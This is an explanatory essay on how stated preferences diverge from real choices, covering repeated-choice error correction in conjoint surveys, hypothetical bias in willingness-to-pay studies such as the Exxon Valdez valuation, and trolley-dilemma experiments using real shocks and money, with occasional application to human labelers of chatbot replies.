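So far, every answer has matched what the person prefers, but real answers also contain slips. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. They reran eight published conjoint experiments, including Ono and Burden's, with 3,289 new respondents. People made five choices and then saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. On average, only 77% chose the same profile both times. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the project's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

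This doesn't mean that 23% of choices were mistakes. Suppose each choice has a probability τ (tau) of being the opposite of what the person prefers. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Solving for τ gives:

τ = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

At 77% agreement, τ, the share of answers that are mistakes, is about 13.3%. This is lower than the 23% of answers that changed, because a mistake on either occasion is enough to make the two answers differ.

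Mistakes of this kind pull every result toward 50%. If 60% of people truly prefer a candidate, only about 57% will choose that candidate, because more people switch away by mistake than switch toward. Clayton and colleagues reverse this with two formulas:

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

corrected AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

With τ at 13.3%, the divisor is about 0.735, so an observed effect of 5 points becomes 6.8.

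For respondents as a whole, the correction makes an effect larger but never changes its sign. But it can change the sign of a difference between groups, because some groups make more mistakes than others. Suppose agreement is 68% among younger respondents and 82% among older ones, which makes the divisors 0.6 and 0.8. Observed effects of 6 points for the younger group and 7 for the older then become 10 and 8.75, so the younger group now shows the larger effect. Clayton and colleagues calculated 1,870 such differences from their eight studies, and about 5% changed sign. In one study, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but the correction reversed this.

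The method assumes that only the underlying preference links a person's two answers. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem more reliable than they are. The method also assumes that mistakes are equally common whichever option a person prefers.

The simplest version uses one mistake rate for all profiles, and decent evidence supports this. Clayton and colleagues measured agreement for 48 pairs of profiles in two separate samples. Pairs with low agreement in one sample did not reliably have low agreement in the other (the correlation was 0.23, which could be chance). The correlation across types of respondents was 0.85, so each group needs its own rate. The method applies only to forced choices between two options, so it would suit labelers who can't record a tie but not those who give scores.

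A changed answer also may not be a mistake. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that an average of 23% of people changed their answers across 53 surveys, and that better question wording barely reduced this. In eight experiments, they told people how likely each candidate was to be the better choice, for example 75% for one and 25% for the other. About half the respondents still divided their votes between the two. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness inherent in people.

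Clayton and colleagues argue that their correction still works if people choose each option with a probability that matches how strongly they favor it. For example, if every labeler picks reply A 75% of the time, agreement will be 62.5%, τ will be 25%, and the corrected share preferring A will be (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 100%. The 100% is right in the sense that everyone leans toward A, but a developer could easily mistake it for strong approval when each labeler has only a weak preference.

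The correction also cannot remove a bias that many people share. The labelers who always picked the assured reply to the panicking user cut the warm reply's share to 45%, and they would pick the assured reply again if they saw the pair a second time. If the other labelers were consistent too, agreement would be 100%, τ would be zero, and the corrected share would still be 45%. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that errors in one direction, such as those from wanting to give a respectable answer, may need a different correction.

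The correction doesn't fix an unrealistic mix of profiles either. Suppose an even mix of chats gives an estimate of +5 for warmth. At 77% agreement, the correction would raise it to +6.8, which is even further from the true value for a chatbot whose users mostly ask medical questions.

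## Paying for goods: what people say and what they spend

People answering a survey don't have to pay for what they choose. This simpler problem remains even after correcting for odd profiles and careless mistakes. Economists have measured it more thoroughly than anyone else because they can compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill prompted much of this research. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could document their lost income, but the spill also upset millions of Americans who would never visit the place. To put a price on that loss, the state of Alaska hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson. Interviewers described a program of escort ships that would prevent a second spill, then asked 1,043 people around the country whether they would vote for it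 if it cost their household a certain amount in a one-time tax. The median household was willing to pay about $31. That came to $2.8 billion across some 91 million households, compared with the $900 million Exxon had already agreed to pay to settle the government's civil claims.

In a contingent valuation survey, people read about an imaginary market for something nobody sells and state what they would do in it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that the central debate is still about whether the method is valid. Exxon paid for research attacking it, and in 1993 a government panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow gave it qualified approval.

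### How much people overstate

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) collected 28 studies that measured both what people said they would pay and what they or similar people actually paid, using the same question format for each. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so in a typical case people who would actually pay $100 say they would pay $135. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very high. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08.

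The Alaskan figure shows how much this skew matters:

| If the ratio were | A stated $31 would really be | Total for all households |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 (the median) | $23 | $2.1 billion |
| 2.60 (the mean) | $12 | $1.1 billion |
| 25.08 (the highest) | $1.24 | $0.1 billion |

Nobody knows which row is closest for Alaska, because nobody can sell coastline protection to one household at a time and see who buys it. Dividing every survey result by the same number doesn't solve the problem, since dividing by 2.60, for example, would leave the typical estimate at about half its true value and the worst one still almost ten times too high.

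The median of 1.35 may also be somewhat low, because seventeen of the comparisons came from a single 1988 study, which Murphy and colleagues list among the few exceptions to the usual overstatement. But Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, found a similar median of 1.41, and a mean of 2.11, in a larger collection of 462 comparisons from 87 studies. In about one comparison in ten, people overstated by a factor of roughly four or more.

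The gap is smaller for things people buy in shops. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found that people overstated what they would pay by an average of 21% across 115 comparisons, though they understated it in 16 of them. This average is lower than those in the other reviews partly because Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios between stated and actual amounts, which gives extreme cases less influence. They also dropped two outliers, including one in which people said they would pay $109 but paid $12.

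Murphy and colleagues think people mostly state small sums accurately. They estimate that people who say they would pay $10 actually pay that much, but that the ratio of stated to actual payment is 1.5 at a stated $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. However, their own simplest model gives a ratio of 1.84 at a stated $7.18. Larger stated sums would also include more inflated answers even if the price of the good made no difference, because inflating an answer makes it larger. Schmidt and Bijmolt instead sorted products by what people actually paid, and found that each extra dollar raised the ratio by only about 0.02%. Their approach has the opposite bias, because a higher actual payment lowers the ratio, so the true effect of price is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

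### Predicting what individuals will do

An average can be nearly right even when the survey is wrong about many of the people in it. Health researchers have checked this by asking patients to choose between hypothetical treatments or services, using the answers to predict who will accept a real one, and comparing each prediction with what the patient did.

Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six such studies, on subjects such as vaccination, sleep apnea and tuberculosis treatment. The surveys correctly identified 88% of the people who went on to accept (the sensitivity) but only 34% of those who declined (the specificity). In these studies about 76% of people accepted. The table applies the two rates to 100 people, first at that level of uptake and then for a less popular service that only 20 would accept:

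| | 76 of 100 accept | 20 of 100 accept |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to accept, and did | 67 | 18 |
| Predicted to accept, but declined | 16 | 53 |
| Predicted to decline, and did | 8 | 27 |
| Predicted to decline, but accepted | 9 | 2 |

For the popular service, the survey's predictions are correct for 75 people, while predicting "yes" for everybody would be correct for 76. Similarly, in the raw data, the surveys made 636 correct predictions out of 844, and always predicting "yes" would have produced 638.

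For the unpopular service, the survey would predict that about 70 people will accept when only 20 do. This column assumes that the two rates stay the same when uptake falls, and they may not. But one of the six studies, on health checks in British pharmacies, had a fairly similar result. The survey predicted that 88 of 128 people would accept, and 34 did.

Quaife and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.60. Roughly, this means that if we pick one person who accepted and one who declined at random, the survey will rate the first as more likely to accept 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that such surveys predict health choices moderately well. That seems generous for individuals but fairer for totals, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Across the six studies, the surveys predicted 700 acceptances and 638 occurred.

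This may explain why Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in the first part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, describe the bias in health surveys as often negligible, although they find it throughout consumer and transport research. Even the totals may make the surveys look more accurate than they were. In the Dutch vaccination study, researchers learned the real decisions of only 27% of the parents who had answered, and people who accept may be easier to trace than people who decline.

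### Is unfamiliarity to blame?

Perhaps people misjudge what they would pay for some goods because they have never bought anything like them. Most shoppers know what they would pay for strawberries, but almost nobody has had to think about what a clean coastline is worth to them. If this is the main cause, real choices about unfamiliar goods should be unreliable too, and imagined choices about familiar goods should be fairly accurate.

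Schläpfer and Fischhoff (2010), in *When Are Preferences Consistent?*, argue that people choose consistently when the task is familiar or comes with cues that can replace familiarity, such as market prices or advice from a trusted source. Real purchases usually have these features and surveys often lack them, so researchers may blame the survey method for problems caused by an unfamiliar task. Their later paper, *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012), reports that adding these two variables substantially improves statistical models of hypothetical bias.

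Other evidence for the familiarity account is mixed. Murphy and colleagues mention a survey about pints of strawberries in which answers matched real purchases, as the account predicts. They also mention several surveys about hunting permits, in which people consistently said they would pay more than they did. Hunters presumably knew what hunting was worth to them, though they may never have had to set a price on a permit.

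Schmidt and Bijmolt tested whether people overstate what they would pay by more when a product is unfamiliar. People overstated about as much for established products as for new ones, and letting them try a product first made no clear difference. The bias was larger for specialty goods, which shoppers take a lot of trouble to find and compare, at 28–40% against 9–19% for everyday goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest this is because specialty goods are less familiar and more complex. That is plausible, but the two more direct tests of familiarity found no clear effect.

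In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues list unfamiliarity as one of many causes of the bias. People may want to look generous, or may put little effort into questions that don't affect them. They may also be bad at imagining, while calm and comfortable, how they will feel when they face the real choice. The review doesn't rank these causes, and the earlier meta-analyses disagree even on simple matters. For example, three of the six that Atozou and colleagues compare found less bias for private goods than for public ones, but one found more. Unfamiliarity probably makes the bias worse in some cases, but it can't be the whole explanation if people also overstate what they would pay for ordinary groceries.

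### Whether the answer will matter

Some economists think researchers have been lumping together two kinds of survey. In *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions* (2007), Richard Carson and Theodore Groves distinguish surveys that people believe might affect a decision they care about from those they believe will affect nothing. People have a reason to answer the first kind carefully, even though no money changes hands during the interview. In the second kind, no answer benefits them more than any other, so economic theory can't be used to predict what they will say.

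Whether respondents also have a reason to be honest depends on the question. Suppose someone would pay up to $30 to protect a bay. In a single yes-or-no vote on a tax that everyone would have to pay, this person does best by saying yes at $20 and no at $40. But if asked whether they would donate $40 to a voluntary fund, they might say yes to help get the fund started, since they can decide later to give nothing. Someone who merely wants a new product to reach the shops also has a reason to say they would buy it. Other surveys give people a reason to understate what they would pay, as when drivers say they would never pay a toll because they hope to prevent one. The bias does vary in size and even in direction, as this account implies.

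In *Truth in Consequentiality* (2012), Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau report a field experiment in Quebec about paying for public tree planting. Some participants made choices that could cost them real money, and others answered questions with no direct financial consequences. The second group's choices were similar to the first group's among people who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy, but not among people who thought their answers hardly mattered.

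This is good evidence that belief matters, but it isn't conclusive, because the beliefs weren't assigned at random. People who expect the government to listen to a survey may differ in other ways from people who don't, such as by being more careful. Penn and Hu's meta-analysis of 131 studies, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), does find less bias in surveys that stress consequences. Labelers fall somewhere between these two groups, since they have good reason to think their answers will affect a product but often can't tell how.

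### What reduces the bias

The most common remedy in choice surveys is a script called cheap talk. Before the questions begin, researchers tell people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, explain why, and ask them to answer as if the choice were real. Other researchers remind people of their budget, have them swear an oath, or give them a word puzzle containing words such as "honest" and "sincere". Others ask people afterward how sure they are and count only the confident answers.

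On average these methods seem to help. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 in studies that used some correction and 1.58 in those that didn't, and the means were 1.42 and 2.52. But these are different studies of different goods, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

Results for single methods are less consistent. Haghani and colleagues found 56 tests of ten types of remedy. In one on food, the word puzzle brought stated values down to the level of real ones, but in another, on environmental policy, it had no significant effect. Cheap talk lowered stated values for apples in a field comparison, though for most of the apples' attributes the reduction could have been chance. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, sensibly suggest that cheap talk sometimes fails because there is little bias for the script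 to remove. They also find that it works better for public goods and when combined with budget reminders.

Certainty questions have sometimes worked very well. In a 1997 study that Haghani and colleagues describe, people promised significantly more donations than they made, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only those who were very certain of their "yes". It is hard to decide how certain people must be for their answers to count. Researchers who have the real payments can usually find a cutoff that makes the promised and actual amounts match, but without those payments they can't check it. Adjusting for uncertainty can also raise the stated values, as it did in a survey on flood protection.

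About half of the 56 tests had no real payments to compare with and treated a lower figure as a better one, which can mislead. Suppose people say they would pay $13.50 but would really pay $10. A stern script that lowers their answer to $6 would look like a success, even though it increases the error from $3.50 to $4.

The surest remedy is to make the choice real. In one method, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, a person states the most they would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below that amount, the person must buy the mug at the drawn price. Someone who values the mug at $6 gains nothing by saying $9, since they might then have to buy it for $8, and nothing by saying $4, since they might miss the chance to get it for $5. For surveys with many choices, researchers can announce that they will pick one at random and carry it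 out, which gives people a reason to take every question seriously. But making choices real works only with things that exist and that somebody can deliver, and researchers often use surveys because the things they are studying meet neither condition.

It is less clear whether asking for choices instead of prices helps. Murphy and colleagues and Penn and Hu found less bias with choice questions, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when they inferred prices from choices between products. But Murphy and colleagues count a question such as "Would you buy this for $5?" as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question about price. So the lower bias may come from yes-or-no questions. Labelers comparing two whole replies are doing something closer to the product comparisons, which showed more bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people may make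 their first choice in a series almost arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it, so that their answers look like stable preferences.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

All these remedies assume that people have a value in mind but report it inaccurately. The most serious objection to contingent valuation is that they may have no such value. This objection rests largely on a study that William Desvousges and colleagues carried out in the early 1990s with funding from Exxon. They asked people in shopping malls what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. One group was told that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

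Saving a hundred times as many birds was therefore worth only 10% more to respondents. The first group offered 4 cents per bird and the third less than a twentieth of a cent. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. No correction factor can fix it, because dividing all three answers by 1.35 or 2.60 leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had proposed in 1992 that people answering such questions are buying moral satisfaction. In their account, people name a sum that feels right for a good cause, and the number of birds hardly affects it. Schläpfer (2021), in *Inadequate Standards in the Valuation of Public Goods and Ecosystem Services*, similarly objects that the answers depend heavily on which response options or scales the survey offers.

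Defenders of the method reply that this was a poor survey. It also told people that the birds at stake were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the total. Someone who noticed those phrases could reasonably think the three programs were much alike. The interviews took place in malls, and people had to name their own figure, whereas the Alaskan survey asked for a vote at a stated price. In 1997 Carson listed more than 30 studies in which people offered more for a larger benefit.

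That shows that people sometimes respond to scope, but not that they respond enough. With a large enough sample, even a rise from $80 to $88 would be statistically significant. It is hard to say how much more people should offer, since the second hundred thousand birds may well matter less to them than the first. The economist Peter Diamond suggested asking one group to value the whole program, another to value its first half, and a third to value the second half, on the understanding that the first half is already in place and paid for. The values of the two halves should add up to roughly the value of the whole, however much the additional birds matter to people. When Desvousges and two colleagues tried this in a survey on river and lake quality, published in 2015, the values of the parts added up to far more than the value of the whole.

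Comparing survey answers with real payments might not reveal this problem. A donor who gives $80 for 2,000 birds may well give $80 for 200,000, and if people state the same amounts in a survey, a researcher would find no hypothetical bias.

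## Trolley dilemmas with real shocks and real money

Economists can check what people say about money by asking them to pay. Moral psychologists have a harder time checking people's answers, because the question they ask most often is whether to kill someone. In the trolley dilemma, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. A consequentialist will pull the lever, while a deontologist may refuse to steer the trolley into anyone. In the footbridge variant, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man.

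Psychologists have long treated answers to trolley dilemmas as a sign of a person's moral commitments, and researchers now use similar questions to ask whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Researchers can't put lives at risk to check these answers, so some have replaced the deaths with harms they can arrange, or can persuade participants they have arranged. Four of their experiments, published between 2012 and 2026, test how well people's answers to imagined dilemmas match their real choices.

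### Money against another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge a £20 note each. Participants then chose 20 times how much of a pound to spend to protect a stranger in another room from an electric shock. Spending the full pound cancelled the shock, spending part of it weakened the shock, and spending nothing meant the strongest shock. After each choice, participants watched the stranger's hand react on video. They thought the video was live, but it was a recording of an accomplice receiving real shocks. At the end, a random draw multiplied their remaining money by up to ten, so someone who spent nothing could receive up to £200.

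Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and imagined what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, while the people with real money kept £12.52. The gap is about two standard deviations (a Cohen's d of 2.05), which is very large for a psychology experiment. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

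However, the two groups answered slightly different questions. The people with real money chose 20 separate sums on a sliding scale, while those given the written version were asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The published figures suggest that the second group treated this as an all-or-nothing choice. If two of the 26 kept the whole £20 and the other 24 kept nothing, the mean amount kept would be £1.54 and the standard deviation £5.43, both within a penny of the published results. The people with real money kept about 63p of each pound, a compromise for which the written question left little room.

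FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more like the real one in steps. One group read a longer description, and another made all 20 choices on a computer. A third group, of 15 people, also met the stranger and felt a sample shock, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People said they would keep more at each step, and the last group kept about as much as the people with real money. With groups this small, the study could have missed a true difference of about £3 in either direction, if answers in the last group varied as much as real choices did. Even so, most of the £11 gap disappeared although the choices had no real consequences. The brief description and the form of the question probably caused more of the gap than the lack of real money did.

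Real choices also depended on what people could see. Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap* reports that in a related brain-scanner experiment, participants kept £15.77 when they saw only the victim's hand and £11.55 when they also saw the face. So there was no single "real" figure for the imagined answers to match.

### One mouse or five

The Cambridge experiment compared the averages of different groups, so it could not show whether people who gave kinder answers went on to behave more kindly. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with students at Ghent University. The students first read ten imaginary dilemmas and rated how appropriate the consequentialist option was, from 1 to 5. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other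 holding one. The experimenter told each student that a very painful but nonlethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, and the students learned this straight afterward. Another 83 students only imagined the scene and said whether they would press the button.

Only 16% of the students standing in front of the cages left the button alone, while 34% of those who imagined the situation said they would (p = 0.017 for the difference).

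Students' ratings of the ten imaginary dilemmas predicted what they said they would do with imaginary mice, but did not clearly predict what they did with real ones. Bostyn and colleagues measured the link with an odds ratio, which is how many times the odds of pressing multiply for each extra point on the rating scale. An odds ratio of 1 means no link. It was 2.14 for the imaginary mice and 1.35 for the real ones, and the second result could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.41). The team concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has "little predictive value for actual behavior". But because 84% of students pressed the button, even a fairly strong link would be hard to see. For a student with an 84% chance of pressing, an extra point raises the chance to 88% at an odds ratio of 1.35 and to 92% at 2.14.

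It is also unclear how real the choice felt. Asked afterward how sure they had been that no shocks would come, students answered 55% on average. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, asked "who was deceived: the participants or the experimenters?" Some evidence favors Bostyn and colleagues, since only 12 students said they had been certain that no shocks would come, most had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the skeptics did not change the results. Hindsight may also have raised the 55% figure, because students gave it in a debriefing where they learned that there had been no shocks. Still, many of them probably had some doubt that the shocks were real.

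### How much the mouse study could detect

The journal published four critical commentaries in 2019. In one, *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that the two odds ratios did not differ significantly. The fact that only one of them was significant doesn't show that imaginary dilemmas predict imagined behavior better than real behavior. On the published figures, the difference between the log odds ratios is slightly less than one standard error.

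In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and agreed that the study was too small for that comparison. But they defended the result for real mice by citing its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They put the power at 80% for an odds ratio of 1.74 and 97% for an odds ratio of 2.14.

These figures look too high. The odds ratio of 1.35 came with a z-score of 0.83, and the standard error follows from those two numbers:

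standard error = ln(1.35) / 0.83 = 0.36

95% interval = exp(0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.36) = about 0.7 to 2.7

The interval includes both 1 (no link) and 2.14 (the link for imaginary mice). With this standard error, the study had about a 56% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.14 and a 33% chance of detecting one of 1.74. The published power figures fit a formula that leaves out the other variables in the model and measures the effect per standard deviation of the ratings (0.7 of a point). The odds ratios seem to be per whole point. If so, the study had only slightly more than an even chance of finding the link it was looking for.

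Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, reanalyzed the same data and got a different answer. The students had also rated the deontological option in each dilemma. Plunkett and Greene subtracted this rating from the rating of the other option and found an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077). Bostyn and colleagues had calculated that the data favored "no link" by 5.6 to 1, but the new analysis favored neither side. Bostyn and Roets object that the two ratings measure separate things and that their own model already included both. That is a reasonable defense of their model, but the evidence for "no link" wasn't strong if it disappears under another sensible analysis.

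### Human volunteers and other people's bonuses

The next experiment was larger, and its shocks were real. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants decided whether two volunteers or a third would receive a painful shock. All three volunteers were working with the experimenters. The participants had answered traditional imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier, according to Bostyn's *Psyche* essay, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. To redirect the shock, participants could walk up to the third volunteer, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder.

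This time the imaginary answers did predict behavior. The paper describes the link as moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls it "only very modest". Both could be fair, because a study of 794 people can clearly show a link that is still little help in guessing what any one of them will do. The imaginary dilemmas were about people, so the answers may be a better guide to how someone treats people than to how they treat mice.

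Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested the link over a much longer time. He found 301 people online who had answered six imaginary life-and-death trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new task, the tracks held bags of money instead of people, and each bag was another participant's $1 bonus. There were 15 scenarios, with zero, one, three or five bags on each track. A random draw picked the scenario that counted and the person in each group whose decision took effect, and that person's own bonus was safe.

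Dickinson classed people as utilitarian (roughly what other researchers call consequentialist) if they destroyed as few bonuses as possible in all 12 scenarios where the two tracks held different numbers of bags. People who had met a similar standard years earlier were 13 percentage points more likely to meet this one. Those who had earlier chosen to do nothing and let the larger number die were 18 points more likely to do the equivalent with money, though only about 14 of the 301 participants did so.

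The 13-point figure needs some care because several of those 12 scenarios had an empty track. Destroying a bonus when the trolley could have gone down an empty track is careless or spiteful, and no moral theory recommends it. In the six real dilemmas, which had bags on both tracks, the difference was 7 points and could more easily be due to chance. About 87% of people minimized the losses in all six, so there was little disagreement to predict. The stakes were also only a dollar per person.

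| Real choice | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Own money or a stranger's pain (2012) | 20 real, 26 imagined | Kept £12.52 for real and £1.53 in imagination |
| Shock for one mouse or five (2018) | 192 real, 83 imagined | 84% redirected the shock and 66% said they would; no clear link for individuals (odds ratio 1.35) |
| Shock for one volunteer or two (2025) | 794 | Imaginary answers moderately predicted choices |
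| Other people's bonuses (2026) | 301 | Consistent utilitarians 13 points more likely to be so again, or 7 points in true dilemmas |

The 2018 mouse study found no evidence that hypothetical judgments predict real behavior, while later studies have found modest or moderate prediction. The change seems to reflect more precise measurement rather than a reversal, since the mouse study never ruled out a moderate link. Dickinson describes the results with mice as mixed, citing Plunkett and Greene and a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group.

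Some personality traits also seem to predict people's answers to imaginary dilemmas but not their behavior. In the mouse study, students with more psychopathic traits gave more consequentialist answers to imaginary dilemmas (a correlation of 0.24), but these traits did not predict who pressed the button. Dickinson similarly found that "dark" traits such as sadism and narcissism had predicted immoral answers to imaginary dilemmas, but not immoral choices about real bonuses. Perhaps people with such traits find it easier to approve of a killing when it is imaginary.

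### Judging, predicting and doing

Three things are easy to confuse in these experiments: judging what is right, predicting what one would do, and acting. In the mouse study, participants judged whether an action was appropriate in each of ten dilemmas. The students who imagined the mice predicted their own behavior by answering "Would you press the button?", while the students in front of the cages actually chose whether to press it. As Colman and colleagues point out, nobody asked the students at the cages what they thought was right in that situation, so the study could not directly compare a person's judgment of that choice with what the person did.

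Suppose someone says they would give up £20 to spare a stranger pain, and then keeps the money. They predicted their own behavior badly, but they may still believe they ought to have paid. Philosophers call this weakness of will, which means acting against your own judgment of what is best. If so, the imagined answer reflected the person's values better than the real choice, which shows only that they didn't live up to them.

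The mouse study provides some evidence that the judgments were sincere. Students reported about 0.6 points more doubt about their decision and 0.7 points more discomfort, both on seven-point scales, for each point lower they had rated the consequentialist option. Since most students pressed the button, many of those who disliked sacrifice in their earlier answers must have pressed it anyway and felt worse about it. We would expect this if their earlier answers were honest but something else determined what they did. It doesn't prove weakness of will, because they may have changed their minds when they saw the five mice. They also had no obvious temptation to press the button, since they gained nothing by it. Weakness of will fits the Cambridge experiment better, where being selfish could pay up to £200.

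Bostyn and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People who have never been in such a situation may misjudge how they would act, or they may give the answer that makes them look good. Only the second explanation implies that people misreport their values. Colman and colleagues prefer a version of the first explanation, known as the hot–cold empathy gap, in which calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will affect them.

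An experiment about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage makes it harder to explain the gap between hypothetical and real choices by a simple wish to look principled. Colman and colleagues asked people whether they would save five children from losing a meal by making one other child lose one. When the choice was hypothetical, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would. When the meals were real, 80% and 49% did. People were therefore less ready to sacrifice the one than they had predicted, whereas with mice they were readier. A wish to look good could explain both results only if holding back looked better with mice and acting looked better with meals, which is possible. Bostyn and Roets point out that the meals were a benefit the experiment created, and that the children were on another continent and would not be affected for weeks.

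Another commentary questioned whether predicting behavior should be the goal, because few of us will ever have to make a trolley decision, but all of us judge people who make hard decisions. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed, and said they had never meant to proclaim the death of trolley dilemmas. A labeler who marks a reply as better is also judging, not predicting which reply they would follow themselves, so their own behavior would not prove the label wrong. But a developer who treats the label as a forecast of what users will do makes the mistake that Colman and colleagues describe.

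### Facing the same choice twice

Participants in the human-shock experiment made the decision twice. After the first choice, they watched the volunteers receive the shock, then faced the same choice about the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

Over the two rounds, the possible outcomes are:

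| Choices | Shocks to the single volunteer | Shocks to each of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect both times | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing both times | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who only wants to minimize the number of shocks will redirect both times, and someone who refuses to cause harm will do nothing both times. The people who chose differently the second time accepted one more shock than the minimum so that nobody would suffer twice. A single dilemma can't reveal this concern, because nobody has been hurt yet when it begins. Researchers using only the first dilemma would have classified these people as consequentialists or deontologists, depending on what they chose.

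Bostyn writes that the first decision "told us nothing" about the second, which is compatible with two-thirds of people sticking with their choice. If 79% of people picked one particular option in each round and the two choices were unrelated, 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or 33%, would switch. Applying the correction that Clayton and colleagues proposed for conjoint experiments would give a 21% rate of mistakes. Their method is for identical questions, but here people answered the second question in light of the first round. In a dataset that recorded only the options and the answers, there would be no way to distinguish people who switched deliberately to be fair from people who were careless.

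Participants also gave reasons that the usual two categories leave out. Some did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Others thought that pain is easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone was already worse off. Someone who lets the pair be shocked for this reason is weighing consequences, although researchers would normally classify the choice as deontological.

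Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, make a more general objection, that a choice reveals the reasoning behind it only if there are just two kinds of reasoning, each always leads to a different choice, and nobody makes mistakes. The participants' explanations count against the first two assumptions. Earlier evidence comes from *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015), which found that people more willing to sacrifice one person for several were no more likely to hold impartial views elsewhere, such as that we should give a significant part of our income to charity.

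### Do strange cases spoil judgment?

Philosophers disagree about whether to trust judgments about such cases in the first place. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that they should mostly stop relying on them. Roughly, the argument is:

1. People's judgments about many philosophical cases vary with things that should not matter, such as the order of the cases, and they also vary between cultures.
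2. Judgments that vary in this way are unreliable.
3. A likely cause is that the cases are unusual and separate features that normally go together, so experience with ordinary cases is a poor guide to them.
4. Judgments about other cases of this kind are therefore probably unreliable too, and we should suspend them.

Defenders of imaginary cases start from the same fact and draw the opposite conclusion:

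1. In ordinary life, morally important features tend to come together. Someone who pushes a man to his death usually also hates him, for example.
2. To find out whether one feature matters by itself, we need two cases that differ only in that feature.
3. Ordinary life rarely supplies such pairs, but we can invent them.
4. If people judge the two cases differently, then the feature matters to their judgment.

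Plunkett and Greene offer a psychological version of the defense. They call trolley dilemmas "high-contrast cognitive probes" and think the dilemmas are useful mainly for the contrast between the lever and footbridge cases. In their view, complaining that the dilemmas don't predict behavior is like complaining that a visual illusion is a poor eye test. But many philosophers use the contrast to work out which actions are wrong. For that, the judgments must be correct as well as informative about the mind, and Machery denies that they are correct.

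The dilemmas in the four experiments were real but still unfamiliar, since nobody has practice at choosing between two cages of mice. If unfamiliarity spoils judgment, it should also spoil real decisions in the laboratory, and we couldn't tell from a mismatch between imagined and real choices which of them to distrust. For example, British and Chinese participants differed by 18 points when they imagined the choice about Ugandan meals and by 31 points when it was real. If cultural variation is a sign of unreliable judgment, the real choices were no more reliable than the imagined ones.

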